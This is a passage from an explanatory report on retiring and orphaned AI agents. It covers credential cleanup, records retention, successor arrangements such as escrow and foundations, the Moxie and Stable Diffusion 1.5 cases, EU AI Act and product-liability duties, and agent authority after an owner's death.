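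A person has to settle any work the agent has left unfinished. Help Net Security's opinion piece on retiring agents recommends sorting this work by whether it can be undone. The person can delete a half-written email to a supplier, but if the agent has sent a payment for processing, they have to call the bank or let the payment go through and correct the accounts. They should use their own login, so that the records don't show the agent acting after its retirement.

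The company also has to keep the records that explain the agent's decisions, and it should secure them as soon as it suspends the agent, before routine deletion begins. Help Net Security gives the hypothetical example of an agent that helped decide who qualified for a loan for 18 months. Two years after the agent is replaced, a rejected applicant's lawyer asks why the loan was denied. A copy of the agent's final settings only shows how it was configured on its last day. To answer, the lender needs theversions of the model and instructions in use on the day of the decision, the data the agent saw, the tools it called and the lending policy in force.

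This conflicts with a security director's advice to IT Brew that cleaning up should leave things almost as if "the agent never existed". That advice suits keys, accounts and trust settings, which an intruder could use, but decision records should be kept and moved to separate storage with a named custodian. The agent's working memory may need to be divided, since some of the customer data in it may be needed for an audit, while the rest can be deleted immediately.

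Finally, someone checks that the access is gone by trying each old credential at every service with a harmless request. One service may refuse a credential that another still accepts, as Liu and colleagues' blocked connection shows. Help Net Security suggests comparing when the company disabled the agent's identity with when anything last acted under it. If the company disabled the invoice agent at 14:00 and its last entry is from 14:20, the accounting software may have been finishing a batch. An entry from 02:00 the next day means a credential still works somewhere.

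### What remains after the agent is gone

The wrong entries also remain. If the invoice agent used an outdated tax rate for six months, switching it off corrects nothing, and the next program to read the accounts will treat its figures as fact. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, uses the title phrase for whatever a withdrawn AI system leaves behind in an organisation, and distinguishes six kinds:

| Kind of debris | What remains | How it might look for the invoice agent |
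|---|---|---|
| Data | Records the system got wrong | Six months of invoices with the old tax rate |
| Procedural | Routines that assume the system still runs | The payment run starts at three, although nothing has entered the night's invoices |
| Capability | Staff who can no longer do the work themselves | Nobody remembers how to match an invoice to a split order |
| Accountability | Nobody assigned to put things right | Suppliers' complaints go round three departments |
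| Equity | Harm to particular people that nobody has remedied | A small supplier still hasn't received its money |
| Legitimacy | Wider distrust of the organisation | Suppliers ask for payment in advance |

Frimpong's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019 the tax authority used an algorithm to flag applications that might be fraudulent, and it counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Switching the algorithm off did not by itself cancel any of those demands. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. The case is much graver than anything an invoice agent is likely to cause, and officials' own conduct caused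 much of the harm, but it shows that the consequences of an automated decision can last for years after the system that made it is switched off.

There is less evidence for Frimpong's other case, a recruiting tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 and abandoned because it was biased against women. Frimpong acknowledges that no independent account shows whether the tool changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants afterwards.

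Frimpong proposes a withdrawal procedure in which an organisation first signs a decision to withdraw the system and preserves its outputs and decision logs. Later steps include checking the data for contamination, comparing written procedures from before and after the system, giving affected people a way to appeal, and naming an officer responsible for what remains. Nobody has tested the procedure. Frimpong notes that it requires an organisation to document its own failures, which could help people sue it, and therefore expects organisations to adopt it only if regulators or large customers demand it, with some legal protection for those that report honestly. For a small internal agent, the most useful parts are probably correcting the records and naming a person to handle complaints.

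### When automatic expiry stops something people need

The main objection to leases is that an agent can be useful without an owner. If the invoice agent loses its access because its owner resigned, suppliers don't get paid, and they may be worse off than if the agent had kept working correctly unattended. A lease makes this interruption certain unless somebody intervenes, while a permanent key creates only a risk that something will go wrong.

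A company can soften this in three ways, and each of them gives up some of the protection.

A grace period keeps the agent running for a set time after HR records the departure, while IT looks for a new owner. A seven-day grace period extends the bound from 4 hours 45 minutes to 7 days, 4 hours and 45 minutes, during which the agent has all its access and no owner. It only delays the interruption by a week unless warnings go to people who will act on them, such as the owner's manager and the teams that depend on the agent, rather than to the departed owner's mailbox.

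In a reduced mode, the agent loses its riskier permissions and keeps the rest. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes something similar for everyday use. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily acquire more, within limits its owner has set. When the extra permissions expire, the agent returns to the baseline. The proposal is a concept intended to keep agents from holding more access than a task needs, but the same arrangement could also be used when an owner leaves. The invoice agent might continue to read invoices and prepare entries for a clerk to approve.

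Reduced mode gives up part of the service and still leaves some risk. An agent that can only read may still leak what it reads, and the clerk may approve 50 entries a day without looking at them. The baseline also needs an end date, or the agent will still have permanent access, though with fewer permissions.

A named deputy takes over the lease as soon as the owner leaves, so the agent needn't stop, but the company can be less sure that the person on record understands the agent. A manager who is the deputy for 40 agents may renew all their leases without checking any of them, much as users who get too many permission requests approve them by reflex, a problem South describes. A deputy from the owner's team may also leave in the same round of redundancies. The arrangement is safer if the deputy's authority lasts only a few weeks, after which the company must appoint a permanent owner or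 suspend the agent.

These measures work better together. Suppose the invoice agent's deputy gets a notice at 13:00, when HR records the departure. If the deputy accepts within 15 minutes, the agent keeps working without interruption. Otherwise it loses its right to change the accounts when its token expires, and for the next 14 days it only prepares entries for a clerk. If it still has no owner after that, the company suspends it. The agent can still make unsupervised changes to the accounts for at most 4 hours 45 minutes, and suppliers get paid in the meantime, though more slowly.

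The right settings depend on how much harm an interruption would do. An agent that warns hospital staff about drug interactions should have two deputies and a long grace period, because a missed warning could kill someone. An agent that buys advertising can stop at once, because a few days of reduced advertising would do the company less harm than the large losses it could suffer if the agent overspent.

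Leases also allow a single outage to stop many agents at once. If tokens last 15 minutes and the register of owners goes offline, every agent that depends on it will stop within 15 minutes. Eight-hour tokens, renewed well before they expire, would survive most outages, but they would raise the bound in the example from 4 hours 45 minutes to 12 hours 30 minutes. A clerical error in the register, such as recording parental leave as a resignation, could also stop an agent. If the agent is suspended, IT can correct the entry and restart it with its settings intact.

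## Who can take over an abandoned AI system?

When the invoice agent's owner resigns, a colleague can take over because the company still has the accounts, the records and the right to use them. If the company behind an AI product closes, a successor has to come from outside and obtain each of these separately. A steward is a successor that maintains the system and takes responsibility for it.

A successor can obtain a system in four main ways. A buyer can purchase it, often from a liquidator. A customer can receive a copy that the developer placed in escrow, which means depositing it with a third party in advance. The developer can also publish the code or weights for anyone to use, or transfer the project to a foundation or a group of volunteers. The table shows what a successor usually receives in each case, unless the parties agree otherwise.

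| | Buyer | Escrow | Publication | Foundation or community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, if the seller owned them | Only if the developer deposited them | Yes, for anyone who downloads them | Yes, if the developer owned them |
| Training data | If the seller has the right to sell it | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Signing keys | If the sale includes them and someone can find them | Only if the developer deposited them | No | Only if the previous holder hands them over |
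| Accounts and domain names | Domain names, usually; accounts only if the supplier agrees | No, the customer opens its own | No | Only if the previous holder hands them over |
| Users' data | Often, within the limits of privacy law | The customer's own data at most | No | Only what the project stored centrally |
| Duty to fix faults | Only under contracts the buyer takes on | No, the customer makes its own repairs | No | A voluntary commitment, within the budget |

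A successor also needs knowledge that may not be in any of the files. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026), a conceptual briefing, gives the invented example of a company whose contract with an AI vendor ends. The software team can carry on because its code repository records the reasons for each change. The policy team still has its finished documents but can't explain the decisions in them, because the reasons were in conversations on the vendor's service. Someone who takes over an agent could have the same trouble with its instructions, and might delete a line that looks pointless without knowing that the developer added it after an accident.

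### Buying a system from a closing company

A buyer can purchase the company or only some of its assets. If it buys the company, the contracts, accounts and data normally stay with the company, although some suppliers can end their contracts when the owner changes. A liquidator often sells the assets separately. A buyer could then take the clinic vendor's program, domain name and customer list without taking on the contracts that require someone to repair the agent. Whether the buyer is liable for the agent's earlier mistakes is a separate legal question.

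A vendor that rents its model from a laboratory has no weights to sell. The buyer gets the software built around the model and needs its own account with the laboratory. If the laboratory has since retired the model, the buyer also has to adapt the software to a different model and test it again.

Customers have little influence over whether a buyer continues the service. Aldebaran made the NAO and Pepper robots used in classrooms and customer service. After it collapsed, the owners' best hope was that another company would acquire its assets and be willing to support the robots, according to Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die*. Owners depend less on a buyer if the product can work without its maker. When the vacuum maker iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, Fortune reported in a headline that owners' robots should still work.

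### How escrow works

An escrow agreement is a contract between a developer, a customer and an escrow agent. The developer deposits a copy of the system with the agent, usually a company that specialises in such deposits, and the agent releases it to the customer if a specified event occurs. The agreement also has to license the customer to use the copy, because having the code does not by itself give the customer the right to run it.

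For ordinary software, the deposit consists mainly of the source code and the instructions for turning it into a working program. An AI product needs more:

- the weights or, if the product uses a laboratory's hosted model, the model's exact name and settings
- the serving software, which loads the weights and passes requests to the model, with the version of every component it needs
- the developer's instructions to the model, the filters on its answers and the definitions of its tools
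- a set of test requests with the results that a working system produced
- the update-signing key, if installed copies accept only signed updates.

API keys and passwords are less useful deposits because they go out of date. The clinic vendor's API key, for example, would stop working when the vendor's payment card failed, even if a copy were safe in escrow. The deposit should instead list the credentials the program needs, so that the customer can create its own.

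An escrow agreement may allow release of the deposited material if the developer becomes insolvent, stops trading or fails to fix a serious fault within a stated time. The customer notifies the escrow agent, which tells the developer and allows some days for an objection. If the developer objects, the release may have to wait for an arbitrator's decision. Events that anyone can check, such as five days without service, are harder to dispute than "inadequate support". Some countries' insolvency laws restrict clauses triggered by insolvency, so a well-drafted agreement includes other triggers too.

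Suppose the clinic's vendor had signed an agreement that triggers release when a liquidator is appointed and allows 14 days for objections, and that a contractor then needs 10 days to get the agent running again. In the earlier example, the liquidator is appointed on day 5, so the clinic would have its own working copy on day 29, one day before the laboratory suspends the vendor's API key. If the agreement allowed 30 days for objections, the copy would not be ready until day 45, and the clinic would have no working agent for 15 days.

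Unless someone tests the deposit, the customer may discover only after its release that it doesn't work. The simplest test is to check that all the files are there and that they open. A much more informative test is to have someone outside the developer's staff start the system on an empty computer, using only the deposit. This can reveal that the program needs a password from an engineer's laptop or a file on the developer's server. The tester then runs the test requests. A model's wording can vary from one run to the next, so the tester should check the result, such as whether the agent booked a free slot, rather than the exact wording. A copy deposited once a year could be almost a year old when the customer needs it, so the developer has to renew the deposit after major updates, and someone has to test it again.

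### Moxie and its last update

Moxie was a companion robot for children that told stories, asked questions and learned about its owner. All of its abilities required a constant connection to an AI system in the cloud, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing.

Embodied's *Closing FAQs* explained that the company's lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. Embodied expected its robots to stop working within days and told owners that its cloud services "cannot be replicated locally". It would have no support staff and offer no warranty repairs or refunds, but if it found a buyer, it would try to prioritise refunds for purchases from the previous 30 days.

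The cloud services were partly replaceable. OSnews quotes a later statement from Embodied that a group of its former technical staff was building OpenMoxie, a local server that owners could run on their own computers. AppleInsider's *Moxie robot may be saved by a last minute open sourcing effort* reported the plan on December 20. The software was ready before Embodied's own servers stopped. Embodied had said in its *OpenMoxie Release* that they would stop by January 30 at the latest.

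Before a robot could use OpenMoxie, the published replacement server, its owner had to install a final update from Embodied. The company could still deliver that update because its servers were running and it could still change the robots' software. If it had lost either the servers or that access before sending the update, owners could have had a complete copy of the new server but no way to connect their robots to it.

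Embodied ran the cloud service that every robot depended on until the closure, after which each household ran its own. DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project with its instructions, lists what an owner needs: a computer on the same home network as the robot, some free software, and an OpenAI account with credit to pay for speech recognition and chat. Because the database and log files are on the owner's computer, parents can stop the service, change the robot's schedule, remove activities and read the logs without asking anyone. They still depend on OpenAI, which can retire a model or refuse their requests.

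The replacement supported daily missions and reading, but it lacked several of the original's newer activities and had no app for parents. Embodied would not provide patches or technical support and referred owners to a forum on Reddit, so parents who had bought a finished toy now had to run its software and, in practice, maintain it. Embodied also made owners responsible for using the software lawfully.

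Some families kept a working robot, but it is unclear how many. Six Degrees of Robotics reports that many owners missed the update but gives no number. The deadline still affects people who buy a Moxie second-hand, because OpenMoxie works only with the right software version, according to the hobby-forum guide *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie*.

Six Degrees of Robotics argues that escrow could have led to a very different outcome. With a tested deposit, a replacement server might have been ready on the day Embodied announced its closure, instead of being built in a hurry by former staff. But escrow normally serves a business with its own technicians, and most families can't do much with source code, so the agreement would have needed to name an organisation to run the service for all of them. The deposit would also have needed to include the last update and a way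 to deliver it.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the missing page

Runway, which makes AI tools for creative work, published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in 2022. Stability AI, which had donated computing power for the training, asked Hugging Face to remove the model as a leak of its intellectual property, according to a Hugging Face employee (julien-c, in *Legal issue(s)*). Runway's chief executive replied in that thread that there had been no breach and that researchers from Runway and LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion. Stability AI withdrew its request. One commenter quoted the licence, which gives every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to reproduce and distribute the model.

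That right became important when Runway took down its own page. The page was gone by August 2024, according to a warning to other users (muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*). Complete copies on people's computers still worked, but other people who had the weights could no longer load them.

Nair, a developer who posts on Hugging Face as dn6, explained why on August 30. Many people store an image model as a single file of weights. To load such a file, the software library Diffusers also needed a description of how the model's parts fit together, which it looked up on Runway's page. Users who had already saved the contents of that page could still load the file as before. For others, the automatic lookup failed, and they had to tell the library to use the description from another model with the same structure. The missing page also affected people who had no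 file of their own, such as users of a demonstration app on Hugging Face that stopped with the message "Repository Not Found".

The missing piece was small and many other people had it, but a company's private model could be much harder to get running again. Running its weights requires knowing exactly how the model's layers are arranged and, for a language model, how text is divided into tokens. If no one outside the defunct company had this information, a buyer might have to reconstruct it by trial and error, and could fail.

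Other users soon published replacements. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a file with the same hash as Runway's original. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different one. The comparison is useful only if someone recorded the original's hash before the page disappeared or still has an original copy. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, by flishh, labels another copy as a mirror of Runway's.

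Each person who uploaded a copy of the model used their own account, so nobody needed Runway's credentials. Runway controlled its own page throughout, and as long as it keeps its account name, no one else can publish a different model under that name. Nobody took over maintenance, so users kept a working model with whatever faults it had in 2022. Comfy-Org describes its copy as an archive of a model several generations out of date, preserved for purposes such as testing.

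### OpenClaw's move to a foundation

OpenClaw, the program that ran the agent in the matplotlib case, got a new steward while its creator was still working on it. In February 2026, Peter Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and remain independent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that the company would continue to support it (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

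Later that year, OpenClaw introduced the foundation, a US non-profit with a small full-time staff. The software remains under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor, and OpenAI is another major donor. AI Engineer, a website that profiles AI organisations, lists Dave Morin as the foundation's chairperson.

The foundation now pays people to maintain OpenClaw, so the project should depend less on one person's spare time. The foundation says Steinberger "keeps making the calls", especially on technical matters. He also leads a team at OpenAI that works on improvements to the shared software. OpenAI has committed to supporting the project's independence, and having other donors makes it easier for the foundation to resist pressure from any one of them, but OpenAI still employs the project's main decision-maker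 and helps fund the foundation.

Before the move, OpenClaw was Steinberger's personal project. In its announcement, the foundation names its staff, donors and partners but doesn't say who now controls the code repository, the domain name or the accounts that publish new versions. If Steinberger and the foundation disagreed, whichever of them held the credentials for these could release a new version without the other's consent. The licence would let the other continue from a copy of the code, but they would have to persuade users to switch.

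OpenClaw runs on users' own machines, so they didn't lose a working system during the move, and the foundation can't stop their agents. Shambaugh would have gained little by complaining to the foundation about the agent MJ Rathbun. The foundation could have published a safer version of the software, but the agent's anonymous operator would have had to install it.

### A safe handover

If another company buys the clinic's vendor while the appointment agent is still running, the buyer should first list the models, programs, accounts, keys, domain names and data stores, and record who can access each one. Old bills can reveal a forgotten supplier. The vendor's engineers should also explain any odd instructions and known faults before they leave, since the buyer may not be able to work out the reasons for them from the files.

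The buyer then creates new keys in its own accounts and tests the agent with them. The buyer should cancel the old keys only after the agent works with the new ones, because doing so earlier could interrupt the service. If someone may be misusing an old key, however, the buyer should cancel it immediately, even if that interrupts the service. Afterwards, the buyer should check that each old key fails, since a change of owner doesn't always cancel old access, as the app tokens on Hugging Face showed.

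Before anyone destroys the old update-signing key, the vendor has to use it to sign one last update that makes the installed apps trust the buyer's new key. Devices that are switched off will miss the change, as some Moxie robots apparently did, so the buyer should keep offering the update for several months. During that time, the buyer has to guard the old key as carefully as the new one.

Before their data moves, users should learn who the new owner is, what will change, how to leave and where to report a fault. For personal data, the buyer should ask for fresh consent and have the vendor delete the records of anyone who declines or doesn't reply, except those the law requires someone to keep. The law may not always require new consent, but a patient who trusted one company with her messages hasn't necessarily agreed to give them to another. In the clinic's case, the clinic should contact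 the patients, since they may never have heard of the vendor.

Much of the work of taking over an abandoned AI system requires the old developer's cooperation. The transfer provision in ETSI's security standard, which is based on a UK government code of practice, also depends on that cooperation. A company that has already laid off its engineers may be unable to explain its program or sign a final update. The best time to prepare a handover is therefore while the company can still pay its staff, even if it hopes to find new investors.

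### When a takeover is worse than closure

A successor may not have enough money to maintain the system. Suppose an engineer to maintain the appointment agent costs $90,000 a year. Split among 200 clinics, that is $450 each. If only 50 clinics remain after the vendor closes, each must pay $1,800, and some of those may leave too. If the new owner then dismisses the engineer, the agent is soon unmaintained again, but the clinics still believe someone is looking after it. If the agent had been shut down instead, they would at least have known to find a replacement.

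Volunteers may lack the time or skill to maintain a system, even if they can get it running. With OpenMoxie, a parent has to keep a small server secure and notice if the robot begins giving a child bad answers. Some parents can do this, and a local server gives them more control than they had before, but others may set it up once and never install another fix. A community that publishes a replacement should state whether anyone is still fixing security flaws in it.

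A buyer may also want the users' data more than the product. Moxie recorded what children said and did and shared data with companies such as Google and OpenAI, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*. Embodied promised to delete all personal data when it dissolved, but if someone bought the company, the data would pass to the new owner, who could use it as its own privacy policy and the law allowed. A sale that kept the robots running could therefore have been worse for the children's privacy than a shutdown.

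A seller can find out whether a buyer wants the product or its users' data by offering the product without the data. A buyer that intends to run the service can ask users for permission to transfer their records and let those who decline start afresh. The service would be somewhat less convenient, and the robot might have to learn a child's name again. If the buyer refuses those terms, the seller has good reason to delete the data and let the product shut down.

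## Who is legally responsible once the developer has gone?

When a company closes without finding a buyer or a steward, its customers keep the legal duties they already had, but nobody automatically inherits the company's own duties. The EU has detailed rules on who must look after an AI system, most of them in the AI Act. The rules that matter most for an abandoned system don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

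### What the AI Act requires of developers and operators

The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, which include those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The provider, usually the developer, must collect and analyse performance data throughout such a system's lifetime. The text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page makes no exception for a system the provider has stopped selling.

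A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the operators. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 20* page sets out these duties. A provider can carry them out only if it still has staff and some way to reach the system.

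Operators have their own duties, listed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. An operator must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It must also keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. An operator whose vendor stored all the logs in the vendor's own cloud account therefore doesn't break this rule when the logs disappear.

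An operator that has reason to think a system is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the operator must contact the provider first. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's duty to report serious incidents, with the necessary adjustments. The provider's duty to repair the system doesn't pass to the operator in the same way. A suspension could therefore last indefinitely, and an operator that depends on the system needs another way to do the work.

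Private individuals who use a system for purely personal purposes have none of these operator duties, under a provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, the Act doesn't require a parent who runs OpenMoxie at home to monitor it or keep its logs.

### Which duties apply, and from when

In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It gave as its reasons that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The main dates, from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are:

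| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Definitions and the first bans on certain practices |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for hiring, education and similar uses |
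| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

The EU has postponed the provider's duty to correct a system and the operator's duty to suspend its use. It did not postpone the provider's monitoring duty, which is in a different chapter. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also delayed, so it should have no practical effect before December 2027 either.

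The transparency duties already bind providers and operators. In *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, Angene (2026) tells employers that the Commission has published guidance on these duties and a voluntary code of practice for AI-generated content. However, telling people that they are dealing with AI doesn't ensure that anyone maintains it.

### Why many older systems may never come under the rules

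The high-risk rules cover a system that was on sale before they took effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Selling one unit before then is enough to exempt the design. For example, a vendor that lawfully sold a single copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell more copies of the same design in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. The exemption doesn't cover practices that the Act bans outright.

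Under the original wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows beside the new text, a system had to be on sale before August 2, 2026 to be exempt. The postponement also exempts hiring tools that go on sale in the 16 months after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case, but private employers have no such deadline.

The exemption was meant to avoid disrupting the market and let people continue to use their systems, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The recital also equates a "significant change" with a "substantial modification" under the Act. Perversely, orphaned systems can stay exempt for as long as they run because nobody is updating their design, while a system whose developer keeps improving it may lose the exemption.

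An operator might also hesitate to repair an old system for fear of bringing it under the full rules. A small security fix probably wouldn't have that effect, but retraining a model on new data might. CERRE's policy paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. A deadline for private operators, like the 2030 one for public authorities, would remove much of the problem.

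### When an operator becomes the provider

An operator does not become a system's provider just by continuing to use it after the original provider has closed. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider in three cases: if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, if it substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants would fall under the third case.

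The new provider takes on duties listed in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, starting with making sure the system meets the Act's technical requirements. To do this, it needs information that only the first provider might have. The amended Act therefore requires the first provider to hand over technical documentation, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. The first provider can avoid this requirement by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

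The Omnibus also made it possible to fine companies that don't cooperate with a new provider. That gives a solvent company a reason to help, but it doesn't help a customer whose vendor no longer exists. That customer would have to test the system itself and reconstruct the missing documentation, which could cost more than replacing the system. The customer would also need a written agreement with any laboratory that supplies the model, setting out the technical access and help needed to comply.

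An operator keeps only its own duties if it leaves an abandoned system alone, but it can take on all the provider's duties by trying to improve the system.

The Act's only rule specifically for bankrupt providers concerns documents. A provider must keep documents such as the system's technical documentation and declaration of conformity available to regulators for ten years after it puts the system on the market. If the provider goes bankrupt or ceases its activity before then, each member state decides how its authorities keep access to them, according to the text of Article 18 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The rule doesn't give operators or a volunteer steward a right to the documents, which they would need to repair the system.

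The AI Office can order a company to keep data and documents that the Office needs to investigate a system it supervises. Such an order could preserve the records of a company that is about to close, if the Office learns of the closure in time.

### Security support and product liability in the EU

A company may close before its support period under the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, ends. Under Article 13(23), a manufacturer that can't meet its obligations because it is closing must inform the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. Most of the Act applies from December 11, 2027. Embodied warned Moxie's owners in 2024, before this was compulsory. The Act doesn't require a closing manufacturer to publish its code or hand over its update-signing key, so users may have time to prepare but still be unable to repair the product.

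The Act places lighter duties on an "open-source software steward", a legal entity other than the manufacturer that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Article 24 requires a steward to have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with the authorities, but regulators can't fine it for breaking the Act. The foundation that took over OpenClaw may qualify, but a volunteer working alone doesn't, because a steward must be a legal entity.

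The Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 governs compensation for injuries. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants have to prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a product's ability to keep learning after its sale is considered in deciding whether it was defective.

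A maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from a missing safety update and the product is still under the maker's control. Suppose a company stops supporting a home robot but can still send it updates. If the company ignores a newly discovered fault that then causes a fire, it may be liable for the damage.

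If the maker has closed, the victim may be able to claim against an importer or whoever made a defective component, such as the laboratory that supplied the model. If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, Article 8(5) allows member states to pay victims through a compensation scheme but doesn't require them to have one.

### What binds companies in the United States and elsewhere

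The United States has no general federal law with comparable duties for abandoned AI systems. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends establishing procedures for decommissioning AI systems safely (Govern 1.7) and assigning responsibility for deactivating systems that don't perform as intended (Manage 2.4). The framework is voluntary guidance, so ignoring it isn't in itself illegal. Singapore's 2026 framework for AI agents is also guidance, and recommends limiting what agents can do and keeping people accountable for them.

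Ordinary law can still make a company pay for the harm its AI system causes. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In Mobley v. Workday, a US case the same year, a court allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, rejected applicants in the US could sue the vendor as well as the employer, as long as the vendor still exists.

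The paper argues that a company can't escape a negligence claim by saying its agent behaved unpredictably, because published incidents have made this general kind of harm foreseeable. It also argues that directors should know about agents that staff use without approval. On that view, the firm with the forgotten invoice agent would struggle to defend itself by saying nobody remembered it. The paper is partly a proposal for new legal technology and draws on several countries' laws, so a court in any of them might disagree.

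Courts have not yet settled how much care a developer owes the public. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A finding against OpenAI, which is still in business, would give other developers a reason to take precautions earlier, but customers of a dissolved company would still have no one to sue.

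### An invented example: a hiring tool without a vendor

A Dutch retailer ranks job applications with a tool that it runs on its own servers. The vendor first sold the tool in January 2028, after the high-risk rules took effect, and dissolved in March 2029, but the tool still works. In June, a recruiter notices that applicants who took a few years off to raise children almost always rank near the bottom, and that most of them are women.

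| Task | Before the vendor dissolved | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the tool across all customers | The vendor | Nobody |
| Monitor the tool at the retailer | The retailer | The retailer |
| Suspend its use there | The retailer | The retailer |
| Report a serious incident to the authorities | The vendor and the retailer | The retailer |
| Correct the tool | The vendor | Nobody, unless the retailer chooses to |
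| Keep the technical documentation available | The vendor | Whoever national law designates |

The retailer has to act, and it should stop using the rankings, tell the market surveillance authority what the recruiter found and preserve its logs. If it receives 500 applications a month and each takes five minutes to read, its recruiters will need about 42 hours a month to read them without the tool. It could try to correct the tool instead, but a substantial modification would make the retailer the provider.

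A rejected applicant can sue the retailer for discrimination, since the retailer made the hiring decision. She may also have a claim against the vendor's insurer or against any money left in the liquidation, depending on national law and how quickly she acts. The Product Liability Directive probably won't help her, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or a lost job on their own.

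The biggest gap is in monitoring. Suppose the retailer gets six applications a month from people with long career breaks. A few poor rankings could be chance, and another recruiter might never notice a pattern. A vendor with 80 similar customers could have compared 480 such applications a month. Once the vendor is dissolved, each employer sees only its own applications, and none has a duty to pool its data with the others. An authority that hears from the retailer could warn the other employers, but it may have trouble finding them if the vendor's customer list is lost.

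If the vendor had first sold the tool in November 2027, the retailer would have no duty under the high-risk rules to monitor it or suspend its use, unless the design changed significantly. The applicant could still sue under discrimination law, but she would first have to suspect a problem, and the retailer would have less legal reason to look for one.

### What happens to an agent's authority when its owner dies

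In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, and can make contracts that bind the principal. Under the traditional common-law rule, this authority ends as soon as the principal dies, even if the agent doesn't know about the death. Under section 3.07 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, it ends only when the agent has notice of the death, and people who deal with the agent also have some protection until they have notice.

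A company's agents lose their authority when the company ceases to exist or, under the *Restatement*, generally when it begins to dissolve. The liquidator can authorise people to act for the company while winding up its affairs, but once that process is over, the company no longer exists and nobody can represent it.

These rules don't fit AI agents well, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and the *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. Suppose a photographer's AI agent, which orders paper for her prints, places a $400 order the day after she dies. A human assistant who knew of her death would have no authority to place the order, but the program can't have notice in the legal sense, and its credentials still work. The supplier might claim the $400 from her estate because she set up the ordering system, while her executor might reply that nobody with authority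 agreed to the purchase. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

The executor can prevent further disputes by notifying the supplier and ending the agent's access. The photographer could have planned for this by setting an expiry date on the agent's permission to spend or by telling her executor which accounts it used.

*Law at the Speed of AI* calls the wider problem a "legal attribution gap". Technical protocols can establish that an agent had permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. The paper proposes registering AI systems as legal objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person. This would help the photographer's supplier find out whom to contact, though someone would still have to update the register after her death.

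### Who pays when nobody can find an owner?

Some agents may have no owner for a victim to sue. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and causes harm years after its owner's death. They propose that the law treat such an agent as a person for certain purposes, so that a court can penalize it.

"A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood" treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. An agent might be able to make contracts and lose its money in a lawsuit without having a right to vote, and nobody would need to decide whether it is conscious. The paper's main comparison is with ships. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind a chain of companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. Authorities can then "arrest" the ship, holding it in port,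 and a court can have it sold if the owner doesn't come forward to settle the claim. By analogy, a court could seize an agent's money or order the arrest of its software.

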